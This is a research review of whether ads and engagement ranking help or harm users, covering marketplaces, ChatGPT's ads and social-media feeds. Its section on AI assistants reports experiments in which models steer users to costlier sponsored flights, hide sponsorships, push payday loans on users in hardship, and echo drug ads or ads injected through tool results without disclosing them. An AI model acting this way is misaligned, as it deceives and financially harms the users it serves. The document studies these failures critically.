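Whether ads improve or worsen results depends more on how much the platform already knows about the items it ranks. Ads made results worse on eBay and in Flipkart's electronics listings, where the platform had a lot of sales data and the products were easy to describe. They helped, or seemed to, in clothing and general web search, where sellers knew things the platform didn't. Yu finds the same pattern across product categories on Amazon. This suggests that the benefits of ads could shrink as recommenders get better at judging new products.

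Hui and Liu suggest that the way platforms charge for ads also affects which sellers advertise. Suppose two kettle sellers each make $10 per sale, but 10% of clicks lead to a sale for the first and only 2% for the second. A click is then worth $1 to the first and 20 cents to the second. If the platform charges 50 cents per click, only the first can afford to advertise. If it charges $3 per sale, much as eBay did, both make $7 on each sale and will advertise. A fee per click therefore does more to keep out sellers whose products people don't want once they have looked at them.

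The studies also measured different things. If someone pays $45 for a kettle that was also available for $40 and is satisfied with it, the purchase counts as a success in every study of clicks, purchases or return visits, but the buyer counts as $5 worse off in a study of prices. The favourable results come mostly from studies of behaviour, so they could easily have missed overpayment. The unfavourable results come from both kinds of study, so the difference in measurement can't explain the whole disagreement.

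### An experiment that would settle it

*Advertising and the Cost of Search* (Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo, 2026) describes a plan to follow 1,200 American internet users for three months each. A third will have an ad blocker, a third will see ads that don't use their personal data, and the rest will see normal targeted ads. The researchers will record how long people take to find and buy what they want, and how satisfied they are with it afterwards. They registered the plan in August 2026, and the trial is now under way and due to run until May 2027.

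The trial is too small to detect modest effects on purchases. If 7.1% of shopping searches end in a purchase when no ads are shown, the smallest change it can reliably detect is 2.9 percentage points, or about 40% of that rate. The trial changes display ads across the web but not the order of products in a shop's listings.

A better test would randomly divide a large shop's users into three groups. The first would see the normal page, the second would see the page without ads, and the third would see products ranked by the shop's best estimate of their value to that user, ignoring fees and margins. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the ads, and comparing the last two would show how far the organic list falls short of a ranking by estimated value to the user. The shop would have to follow users for at least a year, comparing what they paid with the price of the cheapest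 equivalent product and asking how satisfied they were after using what they bought.

This would still miss any rise in prices that all three groups pay. To measure that, the shop would also have to remove ads from randomly chosen whole product categories and wait long enough for sellers to adjust their prices and for the shop to adjust its commission. If prices fell in those categories but the three groups made equally good purchases, the main harm would come from the cost of advertising rather than the order in which people see the products.

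## Whether AI assistants favour sponsors over users

An AI assistant can carry ads without giving biased advice. If the company puts a labelled ad under an answer that the model wrote without seeing the ad, the ad doesn't affect the advice. OpenAI says that ChatGPT works this way. If the company instead tells the model to promote a sponsor, the advice itself becomes an ad. Most of the experiments test how models behave when given such instructions, which may be very different from what ChatGPT does today.

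### Ads beside the answer

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, among adult Americans on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. At the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

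Ads in ChatGPT appear below the answer. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers bid for views or clicks, and OpenAI picks the winner in a second-price auction weighted by relevance. This is similar to search auctions that weight bids by click rate. OpenAI suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation and runs the auction.

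OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It also said that ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. But in April it stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the change log in its *Ad policies* (2026). In July it listed the health and finance businesses that could advertise, mostly in the US and only with its approval. The list includes hospitals, health insurance, supplements, credit cards and personal loans, but not prescription drugs. In August it added that licensed lawyers could advertise too.

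OpenAI still bars ads from conversations in which someone discloses, for example, a serious illness, grief or serious financial hardship. Since September, it has also reserved the right to refuse ads that conflict with its competitive position.

Other companies differ in how far they separate ads from answers. Google can show ads above and below its AI Overviews, and in some markets within them, as Qiu and Mei document. Microsoft's Copilot introduces its ads with a sentence that connects them to the conversation, so some of the text around the ad is also promotional. Anthropic has promised that Claude's users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers. It advertised this promise in a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", quoted in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*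 (2026).

Much of the outside evidence on ChatGPT's ads comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. In July SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, collected ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercial prompts and found ads on about 26% of them, and on 29% of those in healthcare. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that these were commercial queries rather than personal health conversations, so the 29% figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rules. About 14% of the ads were no closer in topic to the prompt they appeared with than to a randomly chosen one. In news and politics, the share was 54%.

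A technical analysis summarised by AI Beat (2026) found that ads reach the user's browser as separate objects, in the same data stream as the answer's text. *Ads inside AI* (2026), which reports tests by the makers of the ad blocker Adblock Plus, found that ads matched the user's prompt rather than the answer, and that the answer sometimes recommended a competitor of the advertiser. Both findings fit OpenAI's promise but can't prove it, because a model could favour sponsors and still sometimes recommend a competitor.

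Ads are also becoming more conversational. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", announced in September, in which a user who clicks on an ad can chat with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. Choi (2026) reports in the Korean article *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로* that OpenAI says it labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers.

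### How to tell whether an ad changed an answer

In full, Qiu and Mei's measure of how much an intervention changes the chance of recommending a product is

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where x is the product, u is the user's preferences, c is the context, such as the conversation so far, and π is the commercial intervention. The symbol ∅ means no intervention. The word "do" means that somebody sets the intervention deliberately, instead of just observing when it happens.

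Comparing conversations that carry an ad with those that don't can make the ad seem to influence an assistant when it has no effect. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain kettle in 30% of the conversations that carry an ad for it, and in 10% of the others. The ad may have had no effect, because the auction chooses conversations in which the kettle is relevant, and the assistant is more likely to recommend it in those conversations anyway. Measuring the ad's effect requires asking the same questions with the ad switched on and off at random.

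OpenAI in effect promises that this difference is zero for every ad. Outsiders could check part of this promise, since people on the free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. An auditor could open many free accounts, turn ads off in a random half of them and compare which products the answers recommend. But this test would miss any favouritism that OpenAI had trained into the model for everybody. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly objects that users can't audit the answers for subtle changes without access to the training data.

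Qiu and Mei sort influence into four tiers, according to what the intervention acts on. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Tier | What the intervention acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertising | Which product the answer names | A kettle maker pays to be the recommended kettle |
| Content framing | How the answer presents a category or topic | Answers about hot drinks dwell on how long stovetop kettles take |
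| Behavioural redirection | What the user does next | The assistant sends the user to a shop instead of explaining how to descale the old kettle |
| Long-term preference shaping | What the user wants | After months of such chats, the user cares more about kitchen gadgets |

The first tier is the easiest to police, because an auditor can search the text for product names. In the second, the sponsor's name may never appear, so the auditor has to compare the answer with one written without the intervention. Existing products and most proposed auctions focus on the first tier, though some auctions would also affect framing. Qiu and Mei worry more about the other three tiers, because users can't discount an influence they can't see. They describe the evidence on those tiers as fragmentary.

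Even without payment from an advertiser, a platform can favour its own products, and outsiders can manipulate a model through the web pages and product descriptions it reads. Paid promotion, self-preference and outside manipulation produce similar answers but call for different remedies.

### Models that know about a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as travel-booking assistants. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from users, said that the booking site had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. Each model then had to advise a user who could take a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at little more than half the price.

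Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases. The models' input included the cheaper flight and all the information needed to identify it as the better deal. These recommendations are adversarial by the definition used for shops and search engines.

Wu and colleagues varied the user's job and circumstances and found that, on average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. When models reasoned in writing before answering, the rate rose by about 17 points for well-off users and fell by about 9 points for poorer users, though the fall was not statistically significant.

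To find out what was driving the choice, the researchers also varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost / wealth) + γ × commission

α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's money and γ is the weight it gives to the company's income. An extra $600 is 10% of the wealth of someone with $6,000 but only 1% for someone with $60,000. A model that weighs the user's loss as a share of wealth will therefore steer richer users to the sponsor more often, even if it has no prejudice against them, and they still get nothing for the extra $600.

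Almost all the models had a moderate to high α. Most also responded to the user's loss, but their response to the size of the commission was much less consistent. This may be partly because some already recommended the sponsor so often that the rate could hardly rise. Even so, the models seem to have recommended the sponsor because it was identified as one, largely regardless of the commission, which suggests they weren't calculating how to maximise the company's revenue.

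The assistants recommended the expensive ticket less often when the user could afford only the cheaper one, but still did so 21% of the time. The rate rose to 32% when the user couldn't afford either ticket.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Most models brought up the sponsored one anyway. Grok 4.1 Fast always did, and GPT-5.1 did in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the user and on whether it reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably at least 93% of the time. Since the researchers assigned sponsorships at random and the sponsored flight always cost more, an honest comparison should have favoured it in at most half of cases.

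Models rarely hid the price, apart from some older and weaker ones, but on average they left out the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one the user wanted, yet it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

In the third set of tests, models had a sponsored service to promote that the user didn't need. Asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it, but many also promoted a sponsored study service. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 25% of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did. When a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended a sponsored payday lender at least 60% of the time. Payday lenders make short-term loans at very high cost. The models' instructions were to promote the lenders only when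 "necessary for the user's benefit".

OpenAI's ad policy would keep a labelled ad out of that last conversation, because the user has disclosed serious financial hardship. But a rule about where ads can appear doesn't govern what the model writes when an operator has asked it to promote a lender. The experiment is therefore closer to a travel site or loan broker building its own assistant on another company's model than to ChatGPT. Such a company needs only a sentence or two in the system prompt to make its assistant promote products, with no auction, ad slot or label.

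Instructions can also make models favour the customer, though not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, though for some the rate stayed well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. Larger models weren't consistently better for users. Larger Claude and Gemini models treated users much better than smaller ones, and larger GPT models slightly better, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them worse.

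AI companies have since released newer models, so the figures for particular models are out of date. The researchers also used only prompts to create the conflict of interest. Training a model to favour sponsors might produce stronger or subtler effects.

### Asking for a table

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on ten models with openly available weights and two OpenAI models from the original list. Their sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternatives $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with a range from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%.

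The researchers then tested four things a user could say to get better advice. The most effective was a short request for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models.

One plausible reason is that recommending the $1,350 flight would look awkward directly under a table showing a similar one for $600. The request also shows that this user wants neutrality, so it is hard to say how much the table itself contributes. A reply that gives the table but recommends neither flight doesn't count as steering, although it leaves more of the work to the user.

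The result is encouraging because asking for a table takes a few seconds and no technical skill. It also shows that the models were able to compare the flights. But users who trust the assistant have no reason to ask for a table. The table also helps only if it includes the better option, so a booking site could defeat the request by withholding the cheaper flight from its assistant.

Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparison to help with payday loans, where the best option may be not to take one. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender or a payday loan as promotion, even if it was a warning, but a manual check suggested this inflated the figures by less than two percentage points.

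The replication also shows how fragile these measurements are. The experiments use another language model as a judge to classify the replies. In an early attempt, Maier and colleagues gave one judge too little space to finish its reasoning, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original results implied about 65%. In another attempt, the judge had access to the tested model's private reasoning and, because the word "sponsoring" appeared there, classified the model as having told the user about the sponsorship. Similar errors in an audit could lead the auditor to clear a biased assistant.

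### An ad that the model merely reads

In both flight studies, the operator gave the model a commercial role. Researchers at Harvard and Mount Sinai tested a milder case, in which the model reads an ad but nobody asks it to favour the product (*The Lancet Digital Health*, November 2026).

The study tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in the versions available in February, on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, a model had to choose between four drugs for a patient, and sometimes a clearly labelled ad for one of them came before the case. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the advertised drug's share of the choices rose from 35% to 47.6% when the ad was shown. Under Qiu and Mei's definition, the ads' influence was about 12.7 percentage points.

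The ads' effect varied widely, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an account on the French medical site iamedicale.org. It was more than 20 points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the ad raised the advertised drug's share of choices from 0% to 100%. Two of the four involved dapagliflozin for heart failure, with different models.

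The ads shifted the models' choices between drugs that were all acceptable, but did not get them to recommend unproven supplements or unsuitable treatments. In most cases the patient probably wouldn't get worse treatment, though the advertised drug might cost more. This bias is hard to catch because a doctor who checked the answer against clinical guidelines would find nothing wrong with it.

The models' explanations usually don't reveal this influence either. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Only 29.9% of answers mentioned the ad, with the share ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. When an answer doesn't mention the ad, a user would not know that much of the reasoning for the drug came from its manufacturer.

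The study placed a single ad directly in the model's input, and each conversation had only one question. The ads beside ChatGPT's answers can't influence its model in this way if their text never enters its input. The important design choice is therefore whether to include that text at any point, for example when the user asks a follow-up question. Labelling the ads doesn't reliably prevent this influence, because most of the models in the study followed ads that were labelled.

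Marketing can also affect an assistant's medical advice without any ads. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five AI models favoured well-known drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, following their choices would have substantially raised the cost of the medicines. An assistant can therefore favour companies that spent heavily on promotion if the promotion made them more visible in the model's training text. Qiu and Mei's definition would not count this as influence by the assistant's advertisers, because it is already part of the baseline.

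### Whether people follow the advice

A biased recommendation does little harm if users ignore it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

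Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Each participant's accuracy is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and the accuracy column gives the average across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
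|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect on people's choices, either on the search page or in the chatbot, but what the chatbot said about those books had a large effect. Going from the search page to the persuasive chatbot was equivalent to getting half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book to switch. All five models could sell the sponsored books when explicitly instructed to, and their results didn't differ significantly, whereas the differences between models were large in the flight and drug studies.

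The labels reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, but even then about half of the participants would have chosen a sponsored book.

The chatbot's effect fell by more than half when it hid its attempts to persuade. Even when it persuaded openly, only 22% of the people who talked to it reported any bias, though 80% of the books they named as promoted really were. Most participants seem to have missed the bias because they didn't suspect the chatbot at all, not because they suspected the wrong books.

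An earlier paper, *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), found that telling a model to include ads in its answers lowered its scores by about 2% on certain benchmarks. Qiu and Mei cite it among several studies in which users often failed to notice ads inside answers, and sometimes found answers with ads at least as helpful as those without. If these findings hold, ordinary quality tests and user ratings would do little to reveal that an assistant had started promoting products.

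The book experiment also gives some support to the view that persuasion is mostly harmless. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so people who had been persuaded to choose a book valued it about as much as people who had chosen for themselves. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real interest rather than grudging compliance.

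When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group. The 5-point drop is small as a share of all participants, but it represents roughly one in seven of those who had first kept the book. The warning and labels did not affect the size of the drop, so some people who had seen the labels throughout still changed their minds once they learned what the chatbot had been doing.

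However, Salvi and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to harm participants who followed the assistant's advice, because the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and participants paid nothing for them. Real companies decide for themselves whether to become sponsors, and those with the worst offers may have the most to gain from a persuasive assistant. Wu and colleagues' models did recommend a much more expensive flight, but only to simulated users, so neither experiment shows how many people would pay an extra $600 for a flight because an assistant recommended it. Many would presumably notice the price, especially if they had another travel site open.

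Of the products on the market, OpenAI's Sponsored Agents look most like the labelled version of the persuasive chatbot, although their users have clicked on an ad first and may be more on their guard. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But trust and satisfaction scores are weak evidence about whether an assistant is steering its users, because participants in the book experiment were more satisfied with every version of the chatbot, including the one that hid its persuasion, than with the search page.

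### Agents that shop for the user

Some assistants now act as shopping agents, which read product listings, compare them and may place the order. Qiu and Mei cite research which found that such agents favour products in certain positions on a page, respond to a platform's endorsements and buy more of a product when its seller rewrites the description. A seller can therefore gain sales from an agent without paying the company that runs it.

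These agents also rely on outside tools, such as flight search services. Many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines MCP servers that insert ads into the results they return. The model reads those results before it answers, so it is in a similar position to the models in the drug study. Even if the company behind the assistant sells no ads, its promise that advertisers don't influence its answers would depend on how well the model resists the ads in those results.

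Early choices matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. If an ad in the first search result leads an agent to compare only three airlines, it can choose fairly among them and still miss the cheapest flight. Asking for a table of the options it compared wouldn't help, because the missing flight wouldn't be in it. To detect the loss, someone would have to rerun the task without the ad and compare the two purchases.

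## How far engagement ranking departs from what users say they want

Meta has acknowledged that some Facebook users like a post and then press "Show Less". A feed that ranks by likes would show them more posts like it. To find out how common such conflicts are, researchers ask people to rate both the posts a feed picked for them and posts picked in some other way, then compare the ratings.

### Ranked tweets and recent tweets

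The most detailed comparison comes from a February 2023 study of Twitter (now X). Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and covered the page so that participants couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, usually about 20, in random order.

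For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. If they considered a tweet political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

The recent tweets are a useful baseline because they reflect whom people choose to follow. If the ranked feed were angry only because its users follow angry people, the recent tweets would be just as angry. The table shows the difference between the ranked and recent tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the results for the recent tweets varied.

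| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

If the results followed a bell curve, a difference of +0.06 would put the ranked feed's average at about the 52nd percentile of the recent tweets, −0.18 at about the 43rd, and +0.47 at about the 68th.

Users therefore only slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked, even though Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, they would have been happier with the unsorted list. The algorithm probably did better on other tweets, since users still preferred its picks overall.

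The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

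The researchers didn't collect promoted tweets, so the audit provides no evidence about advertising. Some of the ranked tweets may have come from Twitter Blue subscribers, whose posts Twitter boosted, but the audit wasn't designed to measure the effect of payment.

### What users would choose instead

Milli and colleagues next built a third feed for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, and its tweets made readers happier.

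However, the new feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republican attacks on Democrats but about as many Democratic attacks on Republicans. The new feed also did no better than Twitter's at improving how readers felt about the other side.

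Tweets can get only three possible scores, so many tie, and the rule for breaking ties matters. When the researchers broke ties against tweets that attacked the other side, the new feed had much less hostility and did not show people more of their own side. This version still never ranks a tweet above one the user rated higher, but the order among equally rated tweets is based on the researchers' values instead of the user's.

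Young adults who built news feeds by hand kept a better political balance than engagement ranking did. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, published in April 2026, reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Each participant chose one of three invented characters (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and arranged an ideal feed for that character from 15 real Facebook posts. The comparison feed sorted the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook.

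The researchers measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which compares the posts two lists share from the top down and gives the most weight to the top. Two unrelated orderings of 15 posts would share, on average, 1.7 of their top five. The participants' feeds overlapped less with the engagement feed than random feeds did, by 0.67 standard deviations. Participants tended to move the most popular posts down or remove them, usually because they considered these posts biased, unreliable or empty.

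Participants' feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did. One participant put Fox News next to CNN on purpose. Four of the 20 participants built something close to the engagement feed. Two of them were deliberately thinking like a social media company, and the other two wanted trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources to trust.

The study probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of feed, because the researchers interviewed only people whose engagement had already conflicted with what they said they wanted. In a screening survey, people spent a minute with eight posts, engaging with whichever they liked, and then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted people as conflicted if they engaged with a low-quality type of post and gave that type no more than one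 coin. By that test, 34 of the 38 people who were otherwise eligible had a conflict. But an even split gives each post 1.25 coins, so someone who gave a post one coin wasn't clearly rejecting it. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, while a real one would have adapted to each character's tastes.

### X since the audit

The system that Milli and colleagues studied no longer exists. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a later experiment with 243 American users of X, run in November and December 2023. A browser extension restricted each user to the ranked feed for one week and to the chronological feed for another. During the ranked week, users loaded about 700 more tweets and engaged with more of them. They rated their satisfaction with X at 3.21 out of 5 in the ranked week and 3.23 in the chronological week, a difference that chance could easily explain.

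Participants had been more satisfied, at 3.38, in an earlier week without restrictions, when 43% of them saw tweets from both feeds. They may have valued being able to switch or found the restrictions annoying.

The ranked feed in this experiment also contained fewer links to news, and those links came from less extreme sources. The earlier audit measured something different, so this result does not necessarily contradict it. Fewer than 2% of the tweets in the later experiment linked to a news site, and angry political tweets often contain no link.

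*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 24% of them were using the chronological feed, even though the ranked one was the default. Those users had deliberately chosen against ranking, though the rest may simply have kept the default.

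When users of the chronological feed moved to the ranked feed, they engaged more and changed whom they followed. By the end of the study, 11.7% of them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning ranking off for users who were used to it had no comparable effect in the opposite direction.

This complicates the Twitter audit, which treated the accounts people follow as their own choice. If ranking had already influenced whom participants followed, the recent tweets also partly reflected the algorithm, and the audit would understate the algorithm's full effect. People who post also adapt to ranking. According to internal Facebook documents reported by The Wall Street Journal (2021), publishers and political parties shifted their posts toward outrage and sensationalism because such posts did well under Facebook's algorithm. Those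 posts would appear in a chronological feed too.

None of these later studies asked users to rate individual tweets, and X's published code can't make up for the missing ratings. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished feed to find what determines it. The system still ranked posts by predicted engagement, but Grok, X's language model, now helped label, moderate and rank them. They found 13 places where the running system depends on something X hasn't released, such as a model or a list of settings. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

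X has also changed how much each kind of engagement counts. In 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5, so a reply now counts ten times as much as a like. That should reduce the advantage of posts that start arguments. It would take a new survey to find out whether users now want to see more of what X shows them.

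### Choices made in a hurry

One explanation for the gap is that people react to posts before they have thought about them, as the impulsive self does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, looked at a bias that many people would disown, favouring others of their own race, gender or religion. They assume that the chance of someone engaging with a post is

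chance of engaging = logistic(u × (1 − b))

where u is how much the person wants the post, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The bias, b, is zero for posts from the person's own group. For other posts it is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose u is 2 for two posts, one from each group. The person engages with the own-group post 88% of the time. They engage with the other post 86% of the time if b is 0.1, but only 77% of the time if they are in a hurry and b is 0.4. The person wants both posts equally, but a platform that records only engagement would conclude otherwise.

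To test this, the researchers asked 981 people to pick four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants were more likely to choose a film if the stranger seemed to belong to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points with 15 minutes and 3.1 points with five. In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no significant favouritism at either speed, so the evidence from people's choices is mixed.

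The researchers then trained a recommender on each set of choices. In the first experiment, the recommender trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about one place for slower choices. In the second, the differences were 3.3 places for hurried choices and 1.9 for slower ones, even though the choices themselves had shown no clear bias.

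Sorting posts by predicted clicks can magnify a tiny difference in the predictions. If a model predicts an 18.1% chance of a click for one group's posts and 18.0% for otherwise identical posts from another, sorting will put every post from the first group above every post from the second.

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post by an individual person among the first 60 posts in their feed. Facebook tended to give higher positions to the posts that users wanted to see. But among posts that a user wanted to see equally, those from friends of the user's own race appeared about 1.2 places higher. The difference was 1.1 places among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims.

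For a smaller group of Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted to or commented on. Own-group posts made up 45% of the ten posts people most wanted to see and 60% of the ten they had engaged with. Facebook's feed fell in between, with own-group posts making up 51% of the first ten it showed.

Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable bias of this kind, and people say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. This fits the theory, but the two systems differ in other ways too. For example, people may react more to close friends, who may more often share their background. The researchers ruled out family ties as the explanation, but not every kind of closeness. A shift of one place in a list of 60 is also small.

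### What platforms learn from their own surveys

Platforms can survey far more people than academics can. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) described showing people two stories and asking which they would rather see. If they picked the one Facebook would have ranked lower, the company treated that as a sign that its ranking needed work.

Facebook later asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported from internal documents that posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Users may still have wanted to see these posts, since someone can enjoy a cruel joke about a politician and want more of them while thinking they are bad for the world. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that widely seen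 posts conflict with users' views about society than that they conflict with what users want in their own feeds.

Facebook now asks viewers of its short videos to rate, on a five-point scale, how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Older signals, such as likes and watch time, identified people's real interests with a precision of 48.3%, and a model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, according to Lakhani's *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement* (2026). If precision has its usual meaning here, about half of the videos that looked like good matches from behaviour were not, according to viewers. That gap is much wider than the one the Twitter audit found, but the 48.3% figure depends heavily on which answers Meta counted as a match,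 and it doesn't measure the share of the whole feed that people wanted.

The Chinese video company Kuaishou, which asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video, found more agreement between surveys and behaviour. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with ones they called unsatisfying. But the question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so the survey misses videos that people reject at once.

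Answers are also scarce. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, asked 15 YouTube Shorts users which topics they wanted more of, then followed them for ten days. About half had a tool that adjusted their feed only when they asked it to, which they rarely did. Only 20.3% of the videos in the users' feeds matched the topics they had chosen. These videos took up 21.0% of their viewing time, so on average they watched them for hardly any longer than the rest. An algorithm that learned from viewing time would have had little basis for showing more of them. The other 80% weren't necessarily unwanted, though, because few people could list everything they might enjoy.

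### How far to trust the answers

People may say they dislike angry political posts because it sounds better than admitting they enjoy them. If so, the −0.18 in the Twitter audit overstates their preference for other posts. But the same participants readily turned down posts from their political opponents, which suggests they were fairly candid, since someone trying to look open-minded would not do that.

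The young adults who built news feeds for invented characters explained each decision aloud to an interviewer. They filled the feeds with balanced, reliable news, but they may have wanted it more for the characters than for themselves.

Agan and colleagues had less reason to worry that participants would hide a preference for their own group, because they didn't tell them the study was about race. When they asked 50 participants to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. To hide the preference, participants would also have had to keep a running count over dozens of posts.

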